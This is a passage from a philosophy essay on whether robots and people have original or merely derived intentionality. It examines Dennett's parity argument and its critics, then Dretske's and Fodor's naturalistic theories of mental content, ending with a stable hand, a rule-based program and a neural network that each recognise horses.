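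(3) Natural selection shaped people as survival machines for genes, so people also exist to serve purposes from outside them.

(4) So if the robot's intentionality is derived for that reason, so is ours.

In the schema for parity arguments, R is "having been built to serve something else's ends". The conclusion is conditional, so an opponent can accept it and argue that since people obviously have original intentionality, being built to serve something else's ends can't rule it out, and the robot may have it too. The philosopher Fred Dretske came close to this when he allowed that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when first made.

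The steps above therefore show only that if the robot's origins deprive it of original intentionality, ours deprive us of it too. Dennett also claims that our intentionality is in fact derived, and for that he relies on his general theory of what it is to have beliefs.

### The intentional stance

*Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) describes Dennett's three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply what we know about causes and effects. From the design stance, we assume that the thing has a function and is well suited to it. For example, an archaeologist who digs up a hammer head can work out from the hole what the end of the missing handle was like. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, attribute beliefs and desires to it, and predict that it will act on them. If a driver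 believes there is an obstacle ahead and doesn't want to crash, we expect the car to stop.

We can take this last stance towards anything. Von Bülow's example is an oxygen atom that "wants" to complete its electron shell and therefore bonds with two hydrogen atoms. The stance adds almost nothing to ordinary chemistry, but it helps a great deal with people. Nobody could predict from physics alone that the car will stop, and anyone who tried would miss what all braking drivers have in common.

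Dennett holds that a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail, whatever internal process produces that behaviour. This supports the claim that our intentionality is real but derived. It is real because the patterns exist, and an observer who ignored them would miss something. But people have no further ingredient that an equally capable robot could lack. Dennett says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. Each gets its meaning from its role in a larger scheme of purposes, and he traces the human scheme back to natural selection.

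Dennett also takes the intentional stance towards natural selection itself. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. This makes sense because the chicks can't defend themselves, and a predator that expects to catch the parent will follow it away from the nest. The bird doesn't understand this reasoning, and neither did its ancestors. In a passage that von Bülow quotes, Dennett says that Mother Nature understood it, and adds, "That is to say: nobody." Yet the behaviour exists because it deceives predators. Dennett says that biologists who explain such behaviour and psychologists who explain actions are using "just one sort of explanation". He thinks natural selection and engineers differ only in degree, since some engineers are brilliant and others simply adopt whatever happens to occur to them.

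Ruth Millikan, a critic on Dennett's own side, thinks he has put the stances in the wrong order. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she argues that the intentional stance depends on the design stance. We can expect a creature that has behaved rationally so far to keep doing so, she argues, because we assume that natural selection, or something it designed, produced its disposition to behave rationally. She compares this to seeing one corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks look like the odd tangle of streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You'd expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had made a map.

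If Millikan is right, Dennett has trouble holding both that beliefs depend on current patterns of behaviour and that they get their meaning from our evolutionary past. If current patterns are enough, it's unclear why we should call our intentionality derived from selection rather than merely caused by it. If the past is essential, some facts about what our states mean go beyond how well an interpretation predicts our behaviour.

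### Authority over our own thoughts

Dennett draws two consequences from the claim that we are like the vending machine. The first is that we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean. Nobody could have learned by examining the device that the meaning of state Q had changed, because nothing in the device had changed. If our thoughts get their meaning in the same way, Jones can't discover by looking inward whether he is thinking of horses or schmorses.

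Dennett's example of meaning without understanding is a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The purpose of this behavior is to remove competitors for food, but the chick doesn't know this. Dennett accepts that the chick differs vastly from a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why. But he thinks they lie at opposite ends of a range, with no point at which creatures begin to have unmistakable access to what their own states mean.

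Jones loses only some of his authority about what he believes. When he says "I believe that's a horse", he reports the belief with the same concept he uses in having it. If his surroundings have given the concept a new meaning, both the belief and the report have changed, so he won't report a belief about horses when he has one about schmorses. But he can't tell the two apart from the inside. The robot would be in a similar position. Dennett says that its opinions about its own states would probably be the best evidence we could easily get about what they mean, although they wouldn't be infallible. Both Jones and the robot have some of this ordinary authority, so it doesn't give us a reason to attribute original intentionality to only one of them.

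### Interpretations that tie

Dennett also concludes that when two interpretations fit everything about a state's use and function equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that animals need these circuits because, before there were buildings, almost the only thing in nature that looked like this was another animal facing them. The signal could therefore mean "vertical symmetry", "something is looking at you", or "predator, rival or mate". Natural selection left no record of which meaning is correct, and Dennett thinks the question has no exact answer. Even a designer's testimony may not settle what something is for. If someone tries to make a pocket watch and produces an object that is useless as a watch but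 excellent as a paperweight, Dennett denies that the maker's intention determines its function.

McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI research, thought Dennett was making too much of such cases. He pointed out in a letter to Dennett that a coded message almost never has two sensible solutions. Claude Shannon had shown how improbable a second solution is when the key is much shorter than the message, since a wrong key must also make sense of every additional line. Haugeland's strings of arithmetical characters allow rival readings partly because they are so short. McCarthy knew of two exceptions among simple substitution ciphers, each a sentence long. He expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one intentional interpretation.

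This seems right about wholesale reinterpretations. No reading of Jones's behaviour, however ingenious, will show that he was thinking about tax law all along. But McCarthy also allows for cases in which everything except a minor detail is settled, and "horse" against "horse or schmorse" is such a case, because the two readings agree about nearly everything Jones has said or done. Millikan reaches a similar view about evolution. It can be vague or ambiguous what natural selection favoured a trait for, but she thinks the vagueness is local, so we can't make a different reading work by adjusting all our other interpretations to fit it. She also finds Dennett unclear about how far his claim goes, since on a single page he moves from saying that there may be no deeper facts about what people believe to saying that there are none.

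Jonathan Bennett accepts that where the evidence leaves a thought's content open, there may be nothing more to know. But in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he complains that Dennett makes interpretation sound haphazard, with only two very mild constraints, when facts about behaviour can constrain it quite strictly. Dennett's two constraints are that we must treat the creature as rational and that we mustn't attribute richer thoughts than its behaviour calls for. He replies that these aren't mild, and he thinks Bennett's own considerations follow from them.

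A tie between interpretations doesn't show that a state lacks original intentionality. Choi (2025), in *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, imagines a series of objects that starts with a chair and ends with a pile of sawdust. There is no exact point at which "chair" stops applying, but the word still has a meaning, though an imprecise one. Jones's thought might likewise be about horses, even if nothing settles whether schmorses count. Choi notes that people who believe in sharp natural boundaries between species won't accept the comparison. But the definition of original intentionality doesn't require aboutness to be precise. So even if Dennett is right about ties, he needs a separate argument that our intentionality is derived.

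### Whether natural selection has purposes to pass on

The word "Paris" gets its meaning from people who think about Paris. If our thoughts get their meaning in a comparable way, they must get it from something that thinks, and genes don't think. The "selfishness" of a gene is a textbook example of as-if intentionality, like the thirst of a dry lawn. A lawn that isn't really thirsty can't make anything else thirsty, and it's hard to see how genes that don't really want anything could give us real wants.

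Dennett raises this objection himself and calls it an embarrassment. He answers that natural selection does the designing, and genes only benefit from it. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it is sensitive to reasons. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but selection favoured them for the pumping. Dennett compares this to the way we describe thoughts. King George IV wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he didn't wonder whether Scott was Scott, even though Scott was the author. Similarly, we can't replace "pumps blood" with "makes a thumping noise" in a statement about what selection favoured hearts for.

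Fodor (1996) rejects this argument in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, arguing that the intentionality of minds is quite different from the teleology of natural selection and that we can't reduce one to the other. He thought that a process containing no representation could not ground a theory of intentionality. Dennett replies in *Granny versus mother nature* that this overlooks the best part of Darwin's theory, which explains how living things can come gradually from non-living ones and how meaning can come by small steps "out of the meaningless". A chain of derivation has to end somewhere, and if it ended in something that already represented the world, we would have to explain that too.

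That is a good answer to Fodor's doubt about foundations, but it undermines Dennett's use of the word "derived". The more successfully he explains how meaning arises from a process that has none, the less sense it makes to say that we got our meaning from that process. Dennett says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. But by his own account selection represents nothing, so it can't have original intentionality.

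Von Bülow argues that the intentional stance doesn't work well on natural selection, so Dennett couldn't appeal to its success there to insist that Mother Nature's purposes are real in the same sense as ours. Predicting an agent involves both its desires and its beliefs, but Mother Nature's beliefs play no part in predicting natural selection. She resembles a breeder who always keeps whichever animals reproduce best. Across life as a whole, she seems to help predators catch their prey while helping the prey escape, which would be an odd plan for a single agent. The heart example doesn't need an agent either. Silent hearts that pumped blood would have spread and noisy ones that didn't pump would not, which is an ordinary causal fact.

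### What natural selection explains

Nanay objects on biological grounds. If our intentionality derives from natural selection as a computer's derives from its programmer, selection must at least help explain why we have the minds we do. Some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains why any organism has the traits it has. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates organisms and doesn't create their traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a female with a useful new trait and a male who lacks it and dies young. The female later has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has it because a mutation produced it in her mother, and she would have it even if her uncle had lived.

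Karen Neander replies that selection can explain traits when its effects accumulate. A mutation that improves a simple eye can occur only in an animal that already has one, and earlier selection may have made such animals numerous. Nanay doesn't settle this dispute, but points out that Dennett's argument relies on the controversial assumption that Sober is wrong. Sober also argues that selection acts on populations and so can't explain the traits of individuals. Nanay thinks this needn't trouble Dennett, who needs selection to explain only why intentionality is present in the human population, not why you in particular have it.

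Nanay's further objection starts from the point that having an outside cause doesn't make something derived. Someone's shirt is white this morning partly because they avoided spilling coffee on it, but the whiteness isn't derived from their carefulness. When we call a computer's intentionality derived, we make the stronger claim that the programmer's design is sufficient to explain what its states are for. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to do so.

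Natural selection favoured your ancestors' hearts, not yours, for pumping blood, and this explains the function of your heart only if it belongs to the same type as theirs. We can't define that type by the function of pumping blood, because that function is what we set out to explain. Shape can't define it either, because the hearts of fish, crocodiles and people differ a lot, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart. Descent alone isn't enough, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of some ancient amphibian and is not a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't solve this, because the eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye seem to be of the same type although they are just as far apart. The two cases differ because selection kept favouring eyes for doing the same thing but came to favour forelimbs for doing something new. Nanay concludes that we can't say how recent is recent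 enough without relying on function again.

I think a defender of Dennett can escape this circle.

We can state what selection favoured past hearts for without mentioning the function of any heart alive today, because it is a historical fact. We can then say that an organ has a function if it descends by copying from organs that did a certain thing, and if selection most recently favoured that lineage for doing it. This explanation doesn't need the type "heart". Origin matters for corkscrews too. If a factory makes one too bent to open anything, it still counts as a corkscrew because of where it came from, much as a malformed heart still counts as a heart. If the objection did succeed, it would count against every theory that bases biological functions on past selection, including Millikan's.

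The white shirt point is more damaging because it holds whatever we decide about hearts. Dennett has to show that our intentionality derives from natural selection in a stronger sense than being caused by it.

### Four conclusions

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa press a related complaint. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), they find four different claims in one of Dennett's later presentations of the argument:

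- Humans lack original intentionality.
- Humans have derived intentionality only.
- There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
- There is no such thing as original intentionality.

They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it means little to say that humans have only the derived kind. And if natural selection has original intentionality, then original intentionality exists. A sympathetic reader might say that Dennett borrows his opponents' distinction, argues that people and robots fall on the same side of it, and then rejects it. That would explain why he seems to assert all four claims, but he would still need to show that people and robots do fall on the same side.

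Adams and Aizawa think the content of human thoughts needn't be derived. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, says that a representation is non-derived if it means what it does independently of other representational or intentional capacities. A white flag doesn't meet this condition, because it means surrender by convention, but in their view thoughts do, since nobody ever agreed that a certain pattern of neurons should mean "dog". *Defending Non-Derived Content* adds that even if our genes give us some innate representations, the genes don't use them. Adams and Aizawa don't restrict non-derived content to brains, and Aizawa explicitly allows that machines could have it, so someone can reject Dennett's conclusion without accepting the asymmetry view.

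Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, also distinguish what gives a representation its meaning from the history that made it possible. Nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but it doesn't follow that the inventors gave those images their meaning.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, replies that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of what gives a thought its underived content. This is fair, because they point to other philosophers' theories and have themselves criticised some of them. Menary also thinks the distinction between derived and underived content is unimportant, since Adams and Aizawa concede that the two kinds of representation differ only in how they get their content. But Dennett's argument is about how thoughts get their content, and his critics' failure to explain this doesn't show that thoughts get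 it from something else.

### Three senses of "derived"

The vending machine, the robot and the person all owe something to what produced them, but they don't all owe it in the same way. "Derived" can mean at least three things:

- An interpreter fixes the meaning. The marks "Paris" name a city because people read them that way, and they would name nothing if everyone stopped.
- A designer or owner assigns a function. A smoke alarm in an empty house still gives a false alarm when steam sets it off, though nobody is there to interpret it, because people built it to detect smoke.
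- Something else caused the capacity to exist. A child can think because her parents had her and raised her, but her thoughts don't mean whatever her parents have in mind.

The vending machine's state has derived meaning because people assign the device a job, and that meaning changes when the franchise-holder assigns a new one. The sleeper also gives the robot a job. But suppose that in 2250 the robot comes to believe that a particular rival is about to break an alliance. The sleeper has never heard of that rival and isn't awake to interpret anything. The sleeper's purposes explain why the robot can form such beliefs, and perhaps what they are useful for, but not why this belief is about that rival. The robot's own dealings with the rival presumably explain that.

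In the human case there is no sleeper. Natural selection caused our capacity to think, and it may have given our organs and mental states functions, but nobody assigned those functions. So the meaning of "purposes" does change during the argument. In step (1) it means what people want from a vending machine, and by step (3) it means the effects that helped genes to spread. If "derived" keeps its original sense of coming from someone's thoughts, (3) doesn't show that our intentionality is derived. If it means only that something else caused the capacity, then our intentionality is derived, but nobody on Searle's side denied that.

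Dennett could repair the argument by saying that assigned purposes were never essential. What the franchise-holder thinks would then matter only because it leads to the device being kept for a certain job, and natural selection also keeps things for the jobs they do. "Derived" would mean "dependent on a history of selection" and would apply to both machines and people. This position is consistent, but selection has no thoughts, so people would still have original intentionality in Speaks's sense, and Dennett would only be describing where it comes from.

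Dennett's argument still challenges anyone who denies the robot original intentionality because of its origins. Two robots could have the same parts, abilities and experiences since being switched on, even though engineers designed one and the other came from a long, unplanned process of random variation and selection. If only the designed robot's intentionality is derived, then it lacks something it would have had if a mindless process had produced it instead of careful engineers. Someone could accept that, or could say that neither robot has original intentionality because both lack consciousness or the right biology. But the second answer does not depend on who built the robot, or why.

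## Theories that ground content in information, learning and causes

If a robot's origins don't settle whether its states are about anything, some other fact must. Naturalistic theories of content hold that this fact is non-mental, such as what causes a state or what reliably accompanies it. To answer the parity argument, such a theory must specify a condition that gives a state content without anyone interpreting it. If people meet that condition and no machine could, defenders of the asymmetry view may have the difference they were looking for. If some machines meet it, then being designed, or processing symbols by their form, doesn't rule out original intentionality, and premise (2) is false for those features.

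Fred Dretske thought of such a theory as a recipe. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes at length an essay in which he remembers trying as a boy to make fudge by melting fudge in a frying pan. He argues that a recipe for thought can't include interpretive attitudes, even other people's, for the same reason that a recipe for candy can't include candy. So he can't use Dennett's intentional stance, because taking that stance is itself an interpretive attitude.

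Jerry Fodor accepted a similar rule. As Boghossian quotes him, he wanted conditions in "non-semantic and non-intentional terms" that suffice for one thing to be about another. Because the conditions only have to suffice, meeting them would show that a machine's states have content, but failing to meet them wouldn't show that the states lack it, since they might have got it in some other way.

### Information

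Dretske explains content mainly in terms of information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) gives the examples of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the animals in the woods, and a ringing phone, which carries the information that someone has dialled its number. They carry this information because the tracks depend lawfully on the animals, and the ringing on the dialling. If your phone and mine ring together by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other call.

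His definition says that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing in question, F is a property it might have, k is what the receiver already knows, and the bar means "given". A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there must be petrol. The second clause excludes what the receiver already knew. Background knowledge can also make a signal more informative. If I know that your knight moved to one of two squares and then learn that it isn't on the first, I also learn that it's on the second.

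Dretske demands a probability of 1 because a lower threshold would allow information to be lost. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a horse and 0.91 probable that it is lame, while the probability that it is a lame horse was as low as 0.82. The signal would then carry the information that the animal is a horse and the information that it is lame, but not the information that it is a lame horse. Information could also disappear along a chain of copies even though every link met the threshold. Dretske adds that if you draw one ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know from the contents of the bag that yours is red. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the demand is a mistake, though not one that is fatal to Dretske's general plan.

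Dretske says that to work out what information a gauge carries, we hold some conditions fixed, such as the soundness of its spring, and ask what varies with what under those conditions. This is his reply to the objection that nothing ever carries information, since a worn spring can make any gauge misread. He admits that the choice of conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and says the same is true of our ordinary concept of knowledge. That may be a fair defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is weaker for a theory of original intentionality, because if people choose which possibilities to ignore, what the signal carries depends partly on them.

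With the background fixed, though, a signal carries its information whether or not anyone notices. Dretske says information was in the world before we were, and that minds are made out of it. Information even has a trace of intentionality. Suppose every ball in a room is plastic, but only by accident. A brain state may depend on a thing's being a ball without depending on its being plastic, and then it carries the information that the thing is a ball but not that it's plastic. In the same way, you can believe that something is a ball without believing that it's plastic.

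Thermometers and radios carry information too. Dretske accepts this and says that we differ from them in "our degree of intentionality". He later argued that even a compass has original intentionality. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that a compass indicates magnetic north, and polar bears may live there, but it doesn't indicate where polar bears live, since some live in zoos. So it matters how we describe what the compass indicates, just as it matters how we describe what a person believes. The argument then assumes that anything with this feature has original intentionality.

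That assumption looks false. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and there are seven days in a week, but eight isn't necessarily greater than the number of days in a week, since people could have chosen a ten-day week. Here too, the truth of the claim depends on how we describe the smaller number, yet nobody concludes that the number eight is about anything. The compass is still a useful example because its needle depends on magnetic north, not on what anyone thinks. If that were enough for original intentionality, machines would have had it for centuries.

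### Why information leaves no room for error

By Dretske's definition, a signal can't carry false information, even if it comes from a stuck compass needle. If a signal carries the information that s is F, the probability that s is F is 1, so s is F. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck.

Beliefs can be false, so they can't just be states that carry information. Suppose that a state in someone's brain, HORSE, usually occurs when she sees a horse but occasionally when she sees a cow at dusk. We'd like to say that HORSE means "horse" and that she is sometimes wrong. But given HORSE, the probability that there's a horse in front of her is less than 1, so HORSE doesn't carry that information. It does carry the information that there's either a horse or a cow at dusk. If its content is the information it carries, she is right every time.

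Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because we can turn any apparent error into a truth by adding an "or" to the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes how widely it applies. A fox in bad light can set off a state we'd like to mean "dog", and so can LSD, a microelectrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Even a dog sets it off by way of an image on the retina. A theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or fox", "dog or electrode", or "doggish image".

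Even an accurate signal carries more information than the corresponding belief. A signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. Dretske's solution is that a belief keeps one piece of information and drops the rest. When you glance around a room you may see all 28 people in it, and your experience contains the information that there are 28, but you don't believe it unless you count. Similarly, a computer has to discard the size and colour of each example to recognise the letter A, rather than pass on everything it receives. Dretske uses the computer to illustrate what a mind does, so he isn't relying on this step to separate minds from machines.

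### What learning adds

If someone fills the tank with water and the fuel gauge reads "full", the gauge is wrong, but only because people gave it the function of indicating fuel. Dretske needs a way for a state to get a function without anyone assigning it, and he thinks learning provides one.

Suppose a teacher shows a child clear examples of horses in good light and corrects her mistakes. By the end of the lessons, HORSE occurs in her only when she sees a horse, and it has begun to control what she does, such as saying "horse" or fetching an apple. According to Dretske, HORSE has acquired the function of carrying the information that a horse is present. If a cow triggers HORSE a year later, that occurrence doesn't carry this information. The child has still made a mistake, because the occurrence belongs to a type of state whose function is to carry it.

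Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. Children keep learning words while they use them, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and adults never entirely stop learning them.

Another of his objections would apply even if a whistle marked the end of training. Suppose that the child sees her first cow at dusk the day after her training ends, and HORSE occurs. If she'd seen the same cow the day before, HORSE would have occurred then too. So she learned to detect things that are either horses or cows seen at dusk, and she is still detecting them correctly. If the content of HORSE is instead fixed by her teacher's intention to teach her about horses, then the child's thought has derived intentionality, because it gets its content from the teacher's intention.

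In *Covariance II*, Cummins adds that real learners seldom, if ever, become perfect indicators of anything. Dretske could count a period as learning only if it ends in perfect indication, but then there may be no learning.

The theory also gives no content to innate states. Dretske accepted this and told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. He held that we appeal to beliefs to explain behaviour that a creature has acquired during its life. Dennett answered that if trial and error can give a state its content over a lifetime, it should be able to do so over the history of a species. Accepting that would require Dretske to base content on natural selection, which he was reluctant to do.

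In a later article, Dretske tried to explain how learning could exclude unwanted contents. He began with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards. This keeps them away from surface water, whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up and dies. We could say that its magnet misrepresented the direction of safe water, or equally that it correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

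Dretske thinks nothing about such a simple creature favours the first description. He then adds a temperature sensor, since deeper water is colder, and an internal switch that responds to either the sensor or the magnet. The switch doesn't track the magnetic field or the temperature alone, but it might still mean "field or temperature". Finally, he supposes that the creature can learn, so new cues can come to operate the switch. There is then no fixed list of cues for it to represent, and only the safe water that the cues indicate stays constant.

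This is a good reason to think a learner's states can be about distant things rather than whatever touches its sensors. But it doesn't rule out cows at dusk, which are just as distant as horses. Cummins also points out that the word "function" is unnecessary to the argument, which depends entirely on what the switch would track under the best conditions. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, likewise concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure suggests how to develop a better theory.

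### What symbols mean to a computer

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske agrees with Searle that computers lack something essential to thought. A computer manipulates symbols but has no access to what they mean. Dretske allows that we can interpret the symbols, but argues that if their meaning depends on our purposes, it makes no difference to what the machine is doing. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he puts this in terms of information, saying that symbols aren't really information unless they have "a relevance for the entity manipulating them". He used the word less strictly in 1983, when he counted computers among the things that carry and process information.

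The learning theory suggests what the missing relevance might be. The connection between a sensor and an alarm exists because a programmer knew that the sensor detects smoke. When a child learns to fetch an apple, HORSE comes to control her behaviour because it was correlated with horses while she was learning. In both cases the information helps to explain why the state does what it does, but in the alarm's case it does so only through the programmer's knowledge.

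In *Computationalism*, Eric Dietrich (1990) replies to both Dretske and Searle by asking what follows if cognition consists in computing functions. To explain how a machine multiplies 4 by 7, we might say that it adds up four sevens, and that after two steps it is in a state that stands for 14. We can't explain what it is computing without saying what its states stand for. If people's thinking is also computation, an explanation of it must assign contents to its states in the same way, so both people and computers have intentionality.

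This parity argument in favour of machines is valid, but it won't persuade someone who denies that minds are computations. Even someone who accepts that they are can ask where the content comes from. Dietrich says that computational explanations are interpretive, and that whether one counts as an explanation depends partly on what theorists find satisfactory. If a state stands for 14 only because a theorist interprets it that way, its content is derived, in the person as well as in the machine. Dietrich has then explained content by appeal to the theorist's interpretation, which already has content, and this is the kind of circularity Dretske warns against.

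Dietrich also argues that symbols can mean something to a computer. Suppose a Lisp program has to work out (+ x 1) when x has the value 6. The machine can't add 1 to the letter x, so it has to look up what x stands for. What it does next therefore depends on whether x has a meaning and on what that meaning is. Dietrich concludes that computers aren't merely formal symbol manipulators.

The look-up is real and doesn't depend on an observer. But, as Dietrich acknowledges, the machine finds another symbol, the numeral "6", not the number six or six of anything. Searle's man in the room could also look up one squiggle in a table and find another. The look-up shows that one symbol can stand for another inside a machine, but not how any symbol comes to be about horses or hamburgers.

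Dietrich's other reply is more damaging to Dretske. Dretske had argued that intentionality is crucial to learning, and Dietrich observes that computers can learn. Dretske eventually came close to agreeing when he allowed that Dennett's robot might acquire original intentionality by learning. The robot's states at first have only the functions that its engineers gave them, but they may gain functions of their own once it has learned from its surroundings.

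So Dretske's objection in 1985 wasn't to silicon or to programs as such. It was to machines whose symbols owe everything to their makers.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without learning periods or functions. His idea was that errors depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his theory as three conditions. In the case of HORSE, the state means "horse" if:

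(1) It is a law that horses cause HORSE.

(2) If anything else causes HORSE, it does so only because horses do, and horses don't cause HORSE only because the other thing does.

(3) This dependence holds at the present time, and isn't just a matter of how the connections came about.

Cows at dusk cause HORSE because people mistake them for horses. If horses stopped causing HORSE, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped because people got better at recognising them, horses would still cause it. The connection with cows depends on the connection with horses and not the other way round, so HORSE means "horse", and applying it to a cow is an error. By contrast, both horses and cows bring to mind a farmer's idea of an animal that needs hay, and neither does so by being mistaken for the other, so that idea may cover both.

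The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but that dependence is in the dog's past. Cummins offers a harder case. A tribe needs a mouse for a potion, and mice are so rare that a girl who has never seen one learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her inner symbol would respond to mice only because she trained on shrews, and she trained on shrews only because the tribe wants mice. Neither the symbol's connection to mice nor its connection to shrews seems more basic, although the symbol means "mouse". Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, which Cummins finds rather ad hoc.

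Cummins also doubts that the dependence runs in only one direction. Horses and cows at dusk both cause HORSE by looking horsey, so there are three ways to break the connections:

- Horsey looks stop causing HORSE. Then neither horses nor cows cause it.
- Horses stop looking horsey, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease. Then cows at dusk still cause HORSE and horses don't.
- Cows at dusk stop looking horsey. Then horses still cause HORSE and cows don't.

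Fodor gets the result he wants if we break the connection with horses in the first way and the connection with cows in the third way. If we broke the connection with horses in the second way, the connection with cows would not depend on it. Cummins admits he has no decisive objection to choosing a different test for each connection, but he finds it hard to believe that HORSE means "horse" *because* of such a complicated pair of facts.

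The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an objection from Adams and Aizawa. A surgeon could presumably trigger HORSE with a microelectrode, whether or not horses had ever caused HORSE. This would violate condition (2), and since an electrode could trigger almost any brain state, the theory might apply to hardly anything.

### Whether the dependence presupposes meaning

The most serious question about Fodor's theory is why cows' ability to cause HORSE should depend on horses' ability to cause it. HORSE is a pattern of activity in the brain, and all sorts of things might cause it. The obvious answer is that HORSE means "horse", and cows cause it when we mistake them for horses. But this answer assumes that HORSE already has a meaning, which is what Fodor wanted the dependence to explain.

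Fodor replied to a closely related worry about how our thoughts track things as remote as protons. The mechanism that connects protons to thoughts about protons surely involves scientific theories and inferences, which have content. Fodor said this doesn't matter, because a theory of content needs only the fact that the connection holds, and we can state that fact without mentioning content. He could say the same about the fact that cows sometimes cause thoughts about horses only because horses do.

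Cummins thinks this satisfies the wording of the rule but not its purpose. He compares it to explaining temperature by saying that hot things contain a lot of caloric, and then defining caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain what caloric is.

Cummins seems right that Fodor hasn't explained how content arises, but the parity argument requires only a reliable test for content. A test can be useful without explaining what it detects, as fever is a useful sign of infection to someone who knows nothing about germs. If Fodor's conditions reliably picked out states with original intentionality, we could apply them to machines even if the dependence held because of what the states meant.

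But the conditions also seem to let in derived intentionality. People who see a cow at dusk may write "horse" in a notebook, but only because they write "horse" when they see horses. So the written word appears to pass Fodor's test. Fodor thought that English words might get their meaning from our thoughts, and he intended his theory for the thoughts. To test for original intentionality, we'd have to add a condition that the connection between the state and the world doesn't pass through anyone else's thoughts.

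### Three ways to watch a gate

No theory of this kind has general support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is no agreed way to separate the causes that fix content from those that don't, and that attempts to do so repeatedly risk presupposing meaning. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says no existing informational or biological account picks out content as precise as we take our thoughts to have. We can still ask where each theory, if true, would draw the line between systems that have content and those that don't.

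Suppose a stable owner wants a gate that opens only for horses. The owner could employ a stable hand, or use a computer with a camera and rules a programmer wrote about height, neck length and leg movement. Or the owner could connect the camera to a neural network that started with random settings and learned from thousands of labelled photographs, with a small correction after each mistake. All three usually get it right, and all three occasionally open the gate for a cow at dusk.

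If carrying information is enough for original intentionality, then all three have it, and so does the gate's creaking hinge, even though none of them has ever misrepresented anything.

Dretske's learning theory distinguishes between the stable hand, the hand-written program and the network. The stable hand learned to recognise horses, so she can mistake a cow for one. The hand-written program learned nothing, and its state has the function of detecting horses only because the programmer assigned it, as the owner of a vending machine gives it the function of detecting quarters. The network did learn, and in one respect it fits the theory better than the stable hand does. Its training ended at a definite moment, when the engineers stopped it and saved the settings, whereas Fodor could find no such moment in human learning.

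His other objection applies equally to the network and the stable hand. If a certain cow at dusk would have fooled the network just before its training stopped, perhaps the network learned to detect horses or cows like that one. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between networks doesn't solve this disjunction problem. They discuss evidence that as AI models grow, they increasingly agree about which inputs resemble each other, which some researchers take as a sign that the models are converging on a representation of reality itself. But if two networks both group cows at dusk with horses, we can't tell from their agreement whether they share a mistake or a broader category. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 study in which many of the similarities between models disappeared once the researchers allowed for the extra chance correlations that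 larger models produce.

If the network's content is derived because people labelled its photographs, then much of what children learn has derived content too, because adults correct them. Adults corrected the stable hand, for example, when she was small and called a cow a horse. A better objection to the network having content of its own is that it doesn't need anything. The bacteria in Dretske's example need to avoid oxygen, and he describes learning as serving a need. If content requires learning that serves the learner's own needs, the network lacks it. A lot of idle human learning would also produce no content, unless curiosity is a need, while a robot that had to find its own fuel might have content.

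Fodor's theory separates them differently, if it does so at all. If someone deletes the rule about necks from the hand-written program, it may stop responding both to horses and to cows at dusk. If someone adds a rule about horns, it stops responding to cows but still responds to horses. The stable hand shows the same pattern, and Cummins's complaint about choosing the tests applies to both. The programmer was thinking about horses when writing the rules, but condition (3) makes the rules' origin irrelevant. The rules would work the same way tomorrow if the programmer died tonight, so the program's state, unlike the word in the notebook, doesn't depend on anyone's present thoughts.

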